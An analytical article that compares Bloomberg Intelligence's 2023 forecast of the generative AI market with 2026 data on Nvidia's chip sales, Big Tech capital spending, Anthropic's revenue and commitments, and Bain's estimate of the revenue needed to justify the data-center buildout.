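Spending on AI hardware has grown much faster than the 2023 forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence (BI) implied. Nvidia alone reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. BI's forecast for training infrastructure, assuming a steady growth rate, works out to about $97 billion for all sellers in the whole of 2026. Customers' payments for generative AI have also grown much faster than the forecast implied, by the best available estimates, but they are still small compared with the cost of the data centers that companies are building, and it isn't clear that they will catch up.

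Nobody publishes actual revenue on BI's definition, so no single statistic shows whether the market has kept pace with the forecast. Calculating that revenue would require the generative AI sales of every chipmaker, cloud company, software firm and advertising seller, and Dubach found that most of them don't report such a figure. For example, a software company may charge one price for a subscription that includes an AI assistant, email and spreadsheets.

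### Two published totals

BI forecast a total market of nearly $128 billion for 2024. The closest thing to a check on that figure is the research firm Berg Insight's estimate of over $130 billion, reported in FutureCIO's *Research finds global generative AI market surpassed US$130 billion in 2024* (2025).

Berg counted only hardware, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) and development platforms, leaving out services and advertising, which BI includes. These omissions have a limited effect, because software and services together made up only 5% of BI's total in 2022, and the same share of $128 billion would be about $6 billion. Berg found that each of its three segments at least doubled in 2024, so its total for 2023 must have been around $65 billion or less, close to BI's $67 billion.

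Still, Berg's total is also an estimate. Morgan Stanley's revenue and hardware figures for 2024 add up to $258 billion, about twice BI's or Berg's figure, and BI's would look far too low by that comparison.

BI's total isn't comparable to the $2.59 trillion that Gartner (2026) forecasts for 2026. Gartner's figure covers all AI, not only generative AI, and 55% of it is infrastructure, a category that includes devices.

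A narrower line in Gartner's forecast covers spending on AI models, which Gartner expected to rise from $15.5 billion in 2025 to $32.6 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure was $6 billion higher than in its previous forecast. The AI company Anthropic took in about $28 billion in the six months to September, so it alone may exceed Gartner's worldwide figure for 2026. Gartner may count some of Anthropic's sales as software, but if it doesn't, its May forecast was already too low by autumn.

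### Segment by segment

BI's segments are easier than its total to compare with outside figures. The segment amounts below are interpolated between BI's 2022 and 2032 figures at a constant growth rate, which is 30% a year for training infrastructure and 79% for software and services.

| Segment | Year | BI | Outside figure | Source | Mismatch in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 2023 | $67 billion | About $65 billion or less | FutureCIO, on Berg Insight | Leaves out services and ads |
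| Whole market | 2024 | $128 billion | Over $130 billion | FutureCIO, on Berg Insight | Leaves out services and ads |
| Training infrastructure | 2025 | $75 billion | About $51 billion in one quarter | Nvidia | One supplier; includes inference and other computing |
| Training infrastructure | 2026 | $97 billion | $107.6 billion in one quarter | Nvidia | One supplier; includes inference and other computing |
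| Software and services | 2023 | $4 billion | $5.1 billion | Johnston | Packaged software only |
| Software and services | 2024 | $6 billion | $45 billion | Morgan Stanley | Includes consumer platforms |
| Software and services | 2025 | $11 billion | $37 billion | Dubach, on Menlo Ventures | US businesses only |
| Software and services | 2026 | $20 billion | About $30 billion in one quarter | DeLong, on Exponential View | All customer payments, perhaps including rented computing |

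Hardware spending is ahead of BI's forecast even if much of Nvidia's data center revenue wasn't for generative AI. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. Adding DeLong's figure of $81.6 billion for the quarter before those gives about $294 billion in nine months. Data centers accounted for 93% of the latest quarter's revenue. At that share, they would have brought in about $273 billion over the nine months. If only half of that was for generative AI, it would still be about $137 billion, well above the $97 billion that BI's forecast implied for training infrastructure in the full year.

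At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia would earn about $430 billion a year in data-center revenue. BI originally forecast $473 billion for training infrastructure from all suppliers in 2032. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects its revenue to grow to about $130 billion next quarter, without any sales of data-center computing chips to China. That quarter is a week longer than usual, though.

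Revenue depends on prices as well as the amount of computing sold. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so making its products cost about a quarter of what customers paid. If rivals forced Nvidia to cut its prices, hardware revenue could fall even if customers installed just as many chips.

Nvidia invests in some of its own customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* describes how the company has become a major investor in AI developers and in the businesses that build their infrastructure. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a developer that spends $600 million of it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's revenue rises by $600 million even though nobody outside the AI industry has bought anything. The chip sales in the table include any such purchases. Exponential View's estimate of about $30 billion avoids this problem because it starts with what customers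 pay.

The table has no row for two important parts of BI's forecast. Rented computing is the largest single line in the 2032 total, but cloud companies report it too inconsistently to give a good figure for comparison. For advertising, a definition as broad as GroupM's can't show whether AI brought in new money. If Meta uses AI to choose ads that more people click on, the benefit appears in its ordinary advertising revenue, and estimates of what customers pay for AI will probably exclude it.

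### Why capital spending isn't revenue

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion in capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers) in 2026, according to company figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so the increase could be as much as 80%.

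Planned spending for 2026 has exceeded most analysts' expectations. In January 2026, the consensus was that spending would grow 34% over the year, according to Wells Fargo analysts quoted by Fortune (2026), who warned that the companies had repeatedly spent more than expected. Plans for 2026 were about $630 billion in February, when *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) described investors as uneasy. By the end of April, the plans had risen to nearly $700 billion.

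The $740 billion is far above the roughly $160 billion that BI's original forecast implied for the whole market in 2026, but it measures capital spending rather than generative AI revenue. It includes land, buildings and power equipment, as well as computers for web search, online shopping and other work that may have nothing to do with generative AI. It also covers capacity that the companies will rent out or use for years. The full price of a server bought in 2026 counts as capital spending that year, while the revenue from it may be spread over the following five years.

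Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-center products to the largest cloud and internet companies in its latest quarter. A year of sales at that pace would be about $240 billion, or roughly a third of the four companies' planned spending. The total share going to AI chips is higher, because the companies also buy chips from other suppliers and make some of their own.

Much AI investment also comes from outside the four companies. Nvidia sold another $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026.

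### What customers pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest recent evidence on customer demand because it has been preparing to go public. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second. That puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), relaying a post on X, puts growth over the past year at 1,127%, which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

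News reports more often quote a bigger number, Anthropic's run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. It was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was $10 billion more than at the end of September, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

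If Anthropic's sales stay at October's pace, it will take in about $20 billion in the fourth quarter and $49 billion over the last three quarters of 2026. The first quarter was presumably smaller than the second, so revenue for the year would be between $49 billion and $60 billion, well below October's annual run rate of $81 billion. Mixing run rates with actual revenue therefore makes a fast-growing company look much larger than it has been, although the run rate is a better guide to what it might take in over the next twelve months.

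One company's growth is also not a reliable measure of the market's. Some of Anthropic's new revenue may have come from customers who left a competitor, and some comes from software firms, such as the maker of Cursor, that charge their own customers for the same service. Still, the increase is large compared with the whole market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5 billion from the second quarter to the third, which is a sixth of what Exponential View estimated customers paid for generative AI in the first quarter.

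Whether Anthropic makes money on these sales depends on the measure. It told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), while a 24/7 Wall St. headline gives an operating loss of $567 million. Both can be true, because adjusted results exclude some costs. Either way, Anthropic was much closer to covering its costs than many critics of AI spending assume.

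Anthropic's future bills are much larger. According to EconoTimes, the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the $451.6 billion comes to about $108 billion a year, more than the company's run rate in October. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, enough to cover only about half a year of those commitments.

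### Can revenue justify the buildout?

In September 2026, Bain estimated that the AI industry would need $6 trillion in yearly revenue by 2031 to pay for its data centers. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by then, and it assumes that capital spending is about 25% of revenue, as it tends to be at cloud providers (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives $6 trillion.

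Bain then estimated where that revenue could come from:

| Source of revenue | Yearly revenue by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200 billion to $400 billion |
| Business uses such as software development, sales and customer service | $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | $100 billion to $200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
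| Simulations and robots | $900 billion |
| Products that don't exist yet | The rest, about $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion |

The first two rows cover existing uses and add up to between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. BI's latest forecast for 2032, excluding training, is $1.64 trillion, which falls within Bain's range, though BI's figure also includes some hardware. The two firms may not disagree much about how large today's kinds of AI business could become, but Bain argues that a market of that size wouldn't be enough.

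The spending side of Bain's calculation is plausible. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Growth of only about 11% a year from there would take it to $1.5 trillion in 2031.

The 25% ratio is much less certain. At 35%, the industry would need $4.3 trillion of revenue, and at 50% it would need $3 trillion. The industry could still be profitable at a higher ratio. If AI companies spent $1.5 trillion a year replacing worn-out equipment and another $750 billion on power, staff and everything else, revenue of $3 trillion would leave them $750 billion of profit before tax, a margin of 25%.

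Bain also applies cloud providers' ratio of capital spending to revenue to the whole industry, even though clouds receive only part of what customers pay. In Exponential View's example of the coding tool Cursor, about $30 of a customer's $100 reaches a cloud company. If that share held everywhere and clouds kept their capital spending to 25% of their own revenue, customers would have to pay $20 trillion a year to support $1.5 trillion of investment. That is implausibly high, so either the ratio will rise or companies will build less. Bain's $6 trillion is best read as a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because a reasonable change in one assumption can move it by trillions of dollars.

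Some of the revenue estimates are generous too. The $900 billion for simulations and robots assumes a 10% cut in research and manufacturing costs. If Bain is counting the full savings, AI companies would collect less than that, because a manufacturer that saves $10 million with an AI system has no reason to pay $10 million for it. Nobody can check the estimate for products that don't exist, which accounts for about half of the $6 trillion. Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue's Gonna Come From* (2026) makes fun of this category but concedes that nobody in 1995 could have imagined most of the ways the internet would create wealth.

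The best argument that revenue will catch up is how fast it is growing. Exponential View estimates that customers were paying for generative AI at a rate of about $120 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026. Payments would have to grow about 72% a year for five years to reach $1.8 trillion, the top of Bain's range for existing uses, or about 119% a year to reach $6 trillion. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster than either rate, and forecasters have underestimated both AI spending and AI revenue several times since 2023.

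Growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Growth of 72% a year for five years is conceivable for a technology improving this quickly, but 119% a year is very unlikely unless AI starts doing a large share of the world's paid work. Bain's technology chairman, David Crawford, said that funding the buildout would require adding about 1% to annual growth in world GDP.

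Revenue is also far below the level Bain considers healthy for this much investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $130 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Goldman (2026), while customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI. That is about 23 cents of revenue for each dollar of investment, compared with Bain's benchmark of four dollars. The comparison is too harsh, because some of the investment isn't for AI and most of the rest is for later years, but it shows how much of the buildout depends on future revenue.

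Companies can build less, so $1.5 trillion a year isn't inevitable. If revenue disappoints, they will probably cut their orders long before 2031. Chip sales, which have done the most to push the market ahead of BI's forecast, would fall first. Nvidia would be exposed because its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter.

Companies could make such cuts well before anyone knows how large the AI market will be, because they have to fund their spending in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Among the five big spenders, only Microsoft still covered its investment from its operations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some companies want to borrow or raise more money to cover the cost. On 30 October, worries about this spending and a poor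 outlook from the chipmaker Intel helped wipe more than $1 trillion off the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 index.
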